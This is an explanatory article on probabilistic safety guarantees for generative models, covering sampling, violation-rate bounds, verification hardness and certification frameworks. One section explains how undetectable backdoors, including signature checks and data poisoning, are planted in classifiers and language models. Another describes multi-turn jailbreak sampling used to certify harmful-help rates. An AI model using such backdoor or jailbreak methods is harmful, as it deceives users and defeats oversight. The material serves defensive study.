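# Probabilistic guarantees for generative models that sample their outputs

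## What a guarantee about a randomly sampled output says

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to an input called a prompt. Most such models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A probabilistic guarantee is a statement about how often a model's outputs meet a stated requirement, such as containing nobody's private email address, together with a proof or statistical argument that the statement is true. Ordinary testing checks a small number of outputs, and a model that passes on all of them can still fail on the next one. How much a guarantee covers depends on where the randomness enters, which for text depends on how a language model writes.

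### How a language model draws an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Most large language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, and each token comes from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

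$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

The temperature $T$ sharpens or flattens the distribution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035 at temperature 1, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to token a. Always taking the most likely token is usually called "temperature zero", and is also known as greedy decoding.

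The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, its probability is

$$\mu_x(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If the toy scores stayed the same at every step, the text "a b a" would have probability 0.71 × 0.26 × 0.71, or about 0.13. Each factor comes from a forward pass, so anyone who can read a model's next-token probabilities can compute the exact probability of any answer. That probability shrinks quickly as answers get longer. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes up about three times in 100,000 draws. A useful claim about behaviour therefore has to cover a set of answers, such as all those that contain an email address.

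At temperature 1, with no tokens cut away, the softmax formula also rules out the claim "the model never outputs X" for any X that the vocabulary can spell within the length limit. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and by the product formula so does every answer that fits within the limit. That probability may be far too small to matter. Small probabilities per step also add up over a long text. In an example of Aboulalaâ's, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

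Developers often cut this tail off. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With $p$ = 0.95 in the toy example, a and b have a combined probability of 0.965, so c's probability drops to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can delete a token with a probability of almost $1-p$. After the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a $p$ of 0.95 would remove "was" along with the nonsensical tokens.

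Truncation makes some "never" claims true, but probably not the ones people care about. It removes tokens that are unlikely at a given step, but every token in a harmful sentence can be likely in its context. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends stating safety requirements for such systems as probabilities, with the probability of violating the policy below some small number $\epsilon$.

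### The parts of a claim

A guarantee about a sampled output has to specify the model and the decoding rule, including the temperature, any truncation and the length limit, because leaving one out can change what the guarantee means. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt from the same model at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Greedy decoding is an extreme case because it produces a single answer per prompt and hides any probability the model gives to the alternatives. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) treats the size of that probability as a separate question, because sampling will eventually produce one of the alternatives.

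Anyone making the claim must also specify which prompts it covers, either one fixed prompt or a prompt distribution, which is an explicit rule for drawing prompts at random. The phrase "typical user questions" is not explicit enough to be such a rule.

The guarantee also depends on the checker, the procedure that decides whether an output meets the specification. Many papers call it an oracle, which makes it sound more reliable than it is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of leaked email addresses for one task and a trained toxicity classifier for another. A checker that is a trained model is called a judge here. A judge can be wrong, and a proof about the sampling doesn't correct its errors, so the guarantee is strictly about the judge's verdicts.

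The guarantee also needs a threshold that the rate must stay above or below, and a confidence level if the evidence comes from random samples. *Lumos* (2025) gives an example: the probability of a safe response, over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm, is at least 0.99. Samples can support that claim at, say, 95% confidence. Testing it also requires a decoding rule and a checker.

Two formulas state the rates that such claims are about. Let $C(x,y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the specification and 0 if it violates it, and let $\mu_x$ be the distribution of answers under the chosen decoding rule. The per-prompt rate is

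$$r(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \mu_x}[C(x,y) = 1] = \sum_y \mu_x(y)\, C(x,y),$$

and the average rate over a prompt distribution $D$ is

$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[r(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x).$$

The per-prompt violation rate is $1 - r(x)$, and the average violation rate is $1 - R(D)$. In the per-prompt rate, the prompt is fixed and only the decoding is random. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the answer as $f(x, \omega)$, a function of the prompt and a random draw $\omega$. The average rate involves two draws, first a prompt and then an answer to it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) define the share of unsafe images from an image model as an average rate, with a separate figure for each of several judges.

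### Two ways to fail one time in a hundred

An average violation rate doesn't show how violations are distributed across prompts. Suppose two models receive prompts from a large pool in which every prompt is equally likely. Model A violates the specification 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B violates it every time on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average violation rate of 1%.

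| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Violation rate on the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Share of prompts with a violation rate above 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Share of prompts with at least one violation in 20 answers | about 18% | 1% |
| Chance that a second answer to the same prompt violates, if the first did | 1% | 100% |

A user who gets a bad answer from model A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one. With model B, asking again doesn't help, and an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can use it to make the model fail every time.

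No claim about the average violation rate can distinguish the two models, however many samples support it. Testing each prompt only once can't distinguish them either, since each answer has a 1% chance of failing in both cases. To tell the models apart, a tester has to run the same prompt repeatedly. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this for image models, with $K$ images for each prompt, and reports two figures. The first is the mean over all prompts of $u_i$, the share of unsafe images for prompt $i$, which estimates the average violation rate. The second is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image ($u_i > 0$). For $K = 20$, the two figures would be about 1% and 18% for model A, and about 1% and 1% for model B.

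Another option is to set a threshold for each prompt and count the prompts that miss it. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when its per-prompt rate is below 0.9, and they bound the share of risky prompts in a distribution. Model A would have none and model B would have 1%. An average also limits this share, because if the average violation rate is $v$, at most a share $v/t$ of the prompts can have a violation rate of $t$ or more. An average of 1% allows up to 2% of prompts to fail at least half the time, or up to 1% to always fail, as in model B.

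In real models, the violation rate varies with the kind of prompt. Friedrich and colleagues tested their image models on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts written to elicit unsafe images. A model trained only on images that their main classifier had not flagged still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time overall, but only about 1% of the time on the safe prompts. Estimating the rate for a single prompt takes many draws, because a prompt with a true violation rate of 5% has a 44% chance of producing no violations in 16 draws.

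### Estimates, confidence bounds, sound bounds and bounds for every prompt

Claims about rates also differ in how certain they are, and people often confuse them. An estimate is a best guess with no proved limit on its error. A confidence bound comes from random samples, using a procedure that is wrong at most a stated fraction of the time. A sound bound is proved to lie on the stated side of the true rate, with no chance of error from sampling.

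Nazeri and colleagues compare all of these on a single prompt. They asked a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, for the ingredients of an explosive, and their checker flagged any answer that named one of three chemicals. Each method could generate up to a thousand tokens. At temperature 1, with only the ten most likely tokens kept at each step, none of the sampled answers was harmful, so the estimated violation rate was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.052. Their own method searches the tree of possible answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds, which gave a proven lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ on the rate.

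The estimate of zero was therefore slightly wrong. The confidence interval was correct but wide, ranging from no harmful answers to one in twenty. The sound bound proved that harmful answers occur but did not limit how often. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that a method that gives only a lower bound on violations can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the violation rate, or equivalently a lower bound on the rate of meeting the specification.

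All of these numbers concern one prompt, and a sound bound on one prompt implies nothing about the same request in other words. A bound that holds for every prompt is a much stronger statement:

$$1 - r(x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all prompts } x.$$

If the probability of a violation is at most $\epsilon$ for every prompt, the average violation rate is at most $\epsilon$ under any prompt distribution, including one that an attacker has chosen. However, a bound on the average does not imply a bound for every prompt. For model B, a confidence bound of 1.5% on the average violation rate would be correct, yet no bound below 100% holds for every prompt. There are far too many prompts to test one by one, so a bound for every prompt has to come from an argument about how the system works.

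Different kinds of guarantee can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues compute sound bounds for each prompt in a random sample, then use the sample to make a confidence statement about the whole distribution of prompts. Only the second step can fail because of an unlucky sample.

### Models without readable output probabilities

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The randomness comes from the starting noise and, with some samplers, from fresh noise at each step (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). The per-prompt rate is still well defined and can be estimated by generating images and checking them, but there are no next-token probabilities to multiply. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) computes the likelihood of a particular image by integrating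 an equation along the whole path from the image back to noise, and the result is a density at one point in a continuous space of images. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) ask how often an edited model still draws something that its developers tried to remove. They call an exact bound intractable and instead compute a confidence bound from samples, allowing for their classifiers' errors. The difficulty comes from how the model generates its output, so it can affect text too. Masked diffusion models for text start with blanks and can fill them in any order, so the probability of one text is a sum over an enormous number of orders, and researchers usually compute only a lower bound on it. *DUEL* (2026) proves that the exact probability can be computed efficiently when a deterministic rule picks which blanks to fill next.

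## Why nobody can test every input

There are too many possible prompts to run a model on each one and check its answers, though that would be the surest way to back a claim about every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The number of possible answers is also huge. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a single prompt has about 10¹⁶⁵ possible answers of 32 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues arrange the answers as a tree with one branch per token at every node, and they note that its size doesn't depend on the model's parameters. A small model therefore takes less compute per run but requires the same number of runs.

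A tester running a million prompts per second would get through about 3 × 10¹³ in a year. A billion machines, each running a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, would have reached about 4 × 10³⁵, which is less than one in 10⁴⁶⁴ of the 100-token prompts. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts would remain. An attacker also has no reason to use only sensible prompts.

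The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A passed test at least shows that an ordinary program handles that input correctly, but a model that samples its outputs may pass on a prompt once and fail on it the next time.

Temperature zero removes this last problem, though it leaves all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts to test. Each prompt has a single answer at that setting, so its rate is either 0 or 1, and one run is usually enough to find out which. Two runs can still disagree when two tokens have almost equal scores. This happens because computers round their sums, and the order of the additions can change the result, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025).

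Testing would go much further if each test also covered nearby inputs. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so an engineer doesn't need to test nine. Neural networks don't allow this kind of inference by default. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that even slight changes to an input can make a network react incorrectly. A proven limit on how fast the output can change would let one test cover a small region, but text has no small changes in this sense because tokens are discrete. A 100-token prompt also has about 10 million variants that differ in one token and about 5 × 10¹³ that differ in two. Testing all of these at a million runs per second would take more than a year and a half.

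### Proof instead of enumeration

A proof about a network could in principle cover all its inputs without testing each one, just as mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers. Katz and colleagues studied this for networks built from ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative value into zero. They consider properties that are linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. For example, a collision-avoidance network must always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input.

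Fixing whether each ReLU node's input is positive or negative makes the whole network linear, and a standard algorithm can then finish the search quickly. But a network with $n$ ReLU nodes has up to $2^n$ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Katz and colleagues argued that no method can avoid this blow-up in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. That means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as the hardest problems with that feature. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input of 0 or 1. For a clause with the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, a ReLU node helps to compute

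$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A last node adds up the clauses. Some input drives this sum to the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. Such a solver exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The published proof did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need, and it mishandled inputs between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange fixed both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and found that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit.

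Language models are transformers, which add a mechanism called attention for combining information from different positions in a text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, and Bergsträßer and colleagues asked a basic question about them. Given a transformer that accepts or rejects a text, is there any text that it accepts? If accepting stands for violating a specification, the answer "no" is a proof of safety on every input. The difficulty depends on what one assumes:

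| Source | Transformer | Text length and arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | Hard attention (only the highest-scoring positions count), rich position information | Any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | The same | At most $n$ tokens | NP-complete if the cost is measured against $n$ itself, NEXPTIME-complete if measured against the number of digits in $n$ |
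| Sälzer and colleagues | Any position information | Any length, fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Each position attends to exactly one other | Any length, fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such network. The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results are weaker, but they still rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues trace the difficulty to counting. A small transformer can implement a counter that runs up to $2^{2^N}$, so the shortest text it accepts can be that long. For $N$ = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

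A deployed model has a maximum prompt length and a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it. Its possible inputs are finite, but there are too many for anyone to test them all. The row with a length limit is probably the closest to practice. In that case, a failing prompt may be very hard to find, though it is easy to confirm once someone has it.

These results also concern a single yes-or-no verdict per text, whereas a rate adds up probabilities over many answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) handles the probabilities by translating a text-generating transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that is easier to analyse. The method needs matrices whose size grows as $|V|^{2\theta}$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\theta$ is a cut-off parameter. With 100,000 tokens and a cut-off of only 3, that is 10³⁰. This figure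 applies to one method and doesn't prove that every other method needs as much computation.

Worst-case hardness means that any exact method will be slow on some networks, but those may not be the networks people care about. For example, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, because their search could ignore many of the nodes. The hardness results also apply only to methods that always give the right answer. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability theorem doesn't rule out incomplete methods, which may sometimes answer "don't know" but never declare an unsafe network safe. Developers could also build networks that are easier to verify, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for transformers that cannot encode large counters.

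The obstacles are more practical for today's large models. *Lumos* lists three: methods that use a model's weights don't scale well, their bounds become too loose to be useful, and companies don't release the weights of their best models.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a serious problem that even a long and varied series of tests would not find. In their example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications from an outside company, and the classifier does well on the bank's test data. But the company has kept a secret method for altering any application slightly, say in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company sells this service to applicants.

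A simple version of the trick uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and chooses a secret string of $n$ bits. An added circuit checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and it takes over the output only if all $n$ results match the string. An ordinary input matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for $n$ = 128. Someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping at most $n$ signs. But anyone who finds the string in the network can use the backdoor too.

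The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoored network contains only the public key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output specified in the message, and otherwise it gives the output of the original model.

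The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, the backdoor works for every training procedure, and no tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can tell the two models apart in polynomial time, however cleverly they choose their tests. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every input. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help to find such an input, although it may well reveal that the network contains a signature checker.

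Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about classifiers, but their argument also applies to sampled text. Suppose a language model has such a signature check built in. Its answers have exactly the same distribution as the clean model's on every prompt without a valid signature, but it can violate the specification every time a prompt has one. So test results, however many, cannot support a claim about every prompt unless there is some other reason to trust whoever trained the model.

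A claim about a stated prompt distribution $D$ survives. The average rates of the two models can differ only through the prompts that trigger the backdoor:

$$|R_{\text{clean}}(D) - R_{\text{backdoored}}(D)| \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \text{ contains a valid signature}].$$

If someone can draw prompts from $D$ efficiently and without the secret key, the probability on the right is negligible, because otherwise they could forge signatures by drawing prompts. A confidence bound from random samples is then as good for the backdoored model as for the clean one. The bound doesn't cover customers who hold the key, since their prompts don't come from $D$. The backdoored model is an extreme form of model B from the previous section, with a share of bad prompts so small that sampling will never hit one.

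### Inspecting the weights and removing the backdoor

Access to the weights would help against the signature backdoor, but not against every backdoor. The 2022 paper also describes backdoors in networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the tampering, even from the complete weights. A verifier that reliably rejected these backdoored networks would also have to reject nearly all honestly trained ones. However, this backdoor is easier to steal because its key is a fixed vector that the attacker adds to the input, so a single pair of original and altered inputs reveals the key.

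In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish them. The result requires a frozen random first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice construction that lets an attacker without the key efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

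*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. None of these results covers a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors without first finding them. Further training can fail to do this, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. They also analysed adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change.

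*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a more promising approach, which it explains with an adding program that gives wrong sums for some inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, one picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the results. The queries look random, so an attacker who has corrupted the sum of $x$ and $y$ gains little, and a majority vote over several values of $u$ makes an error unlikely. The paper proves similar guarantees for models without looking inside them, provided that the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or another function with suitable structure. It is hard to see what such a function would be for open-ended text.

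Defenders have a better chance against backdoors that enter through training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples that pair inputs meeting a secret condition with a malicious response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if the condition reaches the model only through the labels of such examples, it cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. A training run that installs the condition has in effect learned it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the run to obtain a detector.

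Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggering inputs, which the bank in the loan example cannot find. The theorem also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, such as the signature check.

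### Ways round enumeration

Guarantees for large models therefore have to be weaker than exhaustive testing would provide. A tester can sample prompts or answers at random and compute a confidence bound on the violation rate, but supporting a claim that the rate is very low takes many samples without a violation. For a single prompt, a partial search of the answer tree, like that of Nazeri and colleagues, gives a sound lower bound on the violation rate, whichever branches it explores. The true rate can exceed that bound by at most the total probability of the unexplored branches.

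Developers can also restrict the system, for instance by checking each output before a user sees it, so that the guarantee depends less on the model's behaviour. Some researchers derive bounds from a model's weights, so far mostly in small networks. One of these was a transformer small enough that they could test every input and compare the results with their bounds.

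## Certificates from random samples: C3LLM and Lumos

Computing a confidence bound from random samples requires only query access to a model, not its weights or token probabilities. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and its collaborators call this certification, and most of their certificates use a formula that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

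Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from a distribution $D$, samples one answer to each and counts the violations. Write $v = 1 - R(D)$ for the average violation rate. Every sample then has probability $v$ of being a violation, and the number of violations $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} v^k (1-v)^{n-k}$$

The tester knows the count $k$ but not $v$, and so has to work backwards. A candidate value of $v$ is too high if it would make a count as low as $k$ very unlikely, and too low if it would make a count as high as $k$ very unlikely. For 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability below 2.5% on either side. The upper end $v_U$ and the lower end $v_L$ of the interval therefore solve

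$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} v_U^i (1-v_U)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} v_L^i (1-v_L)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

With 3 violations in 300 samples, the best estimate of the violation rate is 1%, and the interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At a true rate of 2.9%, the tester would expect almost nine violations and would see three or fewer only one time in 40. At 0.2%, seeing three or more would be just as rare.

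The upper end of the interval falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under 2.5%. This happens less than 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The lower end likewise rises above the true rate less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time. This argument uses no approximation, so the guarantee holds even for small samples and rare violations.

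When there are no violations, the lower end is zero and only the upper end matters. The tester can then spend the whole 5% on that side and solve $(1-v_U)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$v_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean samples support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million clean samples. If one of the samples is a violation, the tester needs about 4.7 million. The two-sided interval gives about $3.7/n$ for a clean sample, because it reserves half of the error for the other side.

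Nazeri and colleagues point out that both ends of the interval jump when a violation turns up.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the system fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

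Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours, so it has an even chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. To give a program even odds of running for a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours of perfect operation or start with strong reasons to believe in the program. The requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

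Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted a trend to one program's failure probability per input, which fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But testing can't confirm that the failures are independent, because joint failures that occur once in ten million hours would invalidate the claim, and a century of tests would probably not reveal one. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program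 ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Anyone who multiplies a language model's violation rate by a safety filter's miss rate is also assuming that the two kinds of failure are independent.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, since a tester can generate answers much faster than one user would read them. A large developer can generate three million answers. But at a violation rate of one in a million, a service that generates a billion answers a day would still produce up to 1,000 violations a day, and each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many samples. Later methods try to establish lower rates by sampling bad outputs more often than they naturally occur.

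Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The trustworthiness of the test equipment and the checker then mattered more than the number of tests. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate one can support depends on the system and on the money available for testing it.

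### C3LLM: certificates for conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to bound how often a conversation leads a model to give dangerous help. Its framework, C3LLM, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. C3LLM samples whole conversations because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions.

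Each certificate concerns one harmful goal, such as making a toxin. Wang and colleagues took 68 goals from the public benchmark HarmBench, of which 28 are chemical or biological and 40 concern cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote questions that approach it indirectly, for example through a historical figure connected with it, and the researchers kept 100. These questions are the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if they score between 0.4 and 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so that neighbours are related but not near-copies.

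A conversation consists of five different questions, and the model sees all the earlier questions and answers each time it replies. There are about nine billion such sequences for each goal. A Markov process, meaning a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, draws one of them. The state here is the current question together with the set of questions already used. Wang and colleagues tried three sampling schemes:

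- **Random node** picks each question at random from the unused ones. With probability 0.2, it also puts a jailbreak in front of the question, which is a text written to get round a model's safety training.
- **Graph path** follows the edges, so that each question relates to the one before. It picks the last question first and walks backwards. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be close to the harmful goal.
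- **Adaptive with rejection** reacts to the model. After an answer, neighbours that are at least as close to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the extra weight goes to the neighbours that are further away.

GPT-4o is the judge, and a conversation counts as catastrophic if any of its five answers reveals the information specified in the goal. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each goal under each scheme and computed a 95% interval. Including both versions of graph path, this gives 272 certificates and 68,000 answers for each model. The table shows the results for cybercrime, in percent. Each cell gives the medians of the intervals' lower and upper ends over the 40 goals.

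| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path, any last question | Graph path, last question near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
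| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |

The highest lower bound, about 72% for DeepSeek-R1, corresponds to 42 or 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. It is the median of 40 certificates, so about half of the goals had a lower bound below it. At the low end of the table, 50 conversations with no catastrophic result give an upper bound of 7.1%, which still allows one catastrophic conversation in 14. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results are weak evidence about current ones.

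Wang and colleagues also asked the same questions one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 certificates. Part of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. A comparison with fixed sequences of five questions is fairer, and there the count drops to 22. Context still seems to matter, because some models refused a question on its own but answered it in the middle of a longer conversation.

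### Lumos: certificates as programs

C3LLM's sampling code handles one kind of test. In *Lumos*, members of the same group later introduced a small programming language for certificates in general. A specification in this language is a program that draws one random prompt, queries the model and returns a verdict. Its first line sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the type of interval. Lumos runs the program once per sample and computes the interval from the verdicts.

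Every run starts from the same state with fresh random numbers, which keeps the samples independent. Within a run, a question may depend on earlier answers, as in the adaptive scheme, because the whole conversation counts as one sample. Judges and other outside tools must not keep any data from earlier runs, even in a cache. Their behaviour also must not change during the test, as it would if a provider updated a judge model halfway through.

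The group's earlier certificates fit the same form. One measures bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in, for example, the gender of an engineer. Both prompts in a pair get the same random prefix, which the program assembles from pieces of a jailbreak. A classifier then decides whether the two answers treat the person alike. Another certificate measures reading comprehension. It draws connected facts from a medical database with over 100,000 entries, uses them to generate a long passage and a multiple-choice question, and checks the model's choice against the database. A typical question asks which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another.

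The new application in Lumos is driving. The program picks a road scene at random, a simulator renders it as an image, and a model that accepts images answers a yes-or-no question about it. Lumos tests two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, at temperature zero with 200 samples per specification. In one test, the model is asked whether a right turn is possible, and the road is always clear for one. The 95% interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather. In heavy rain it was right 6% of the time, with an interval of 3% to 10%.

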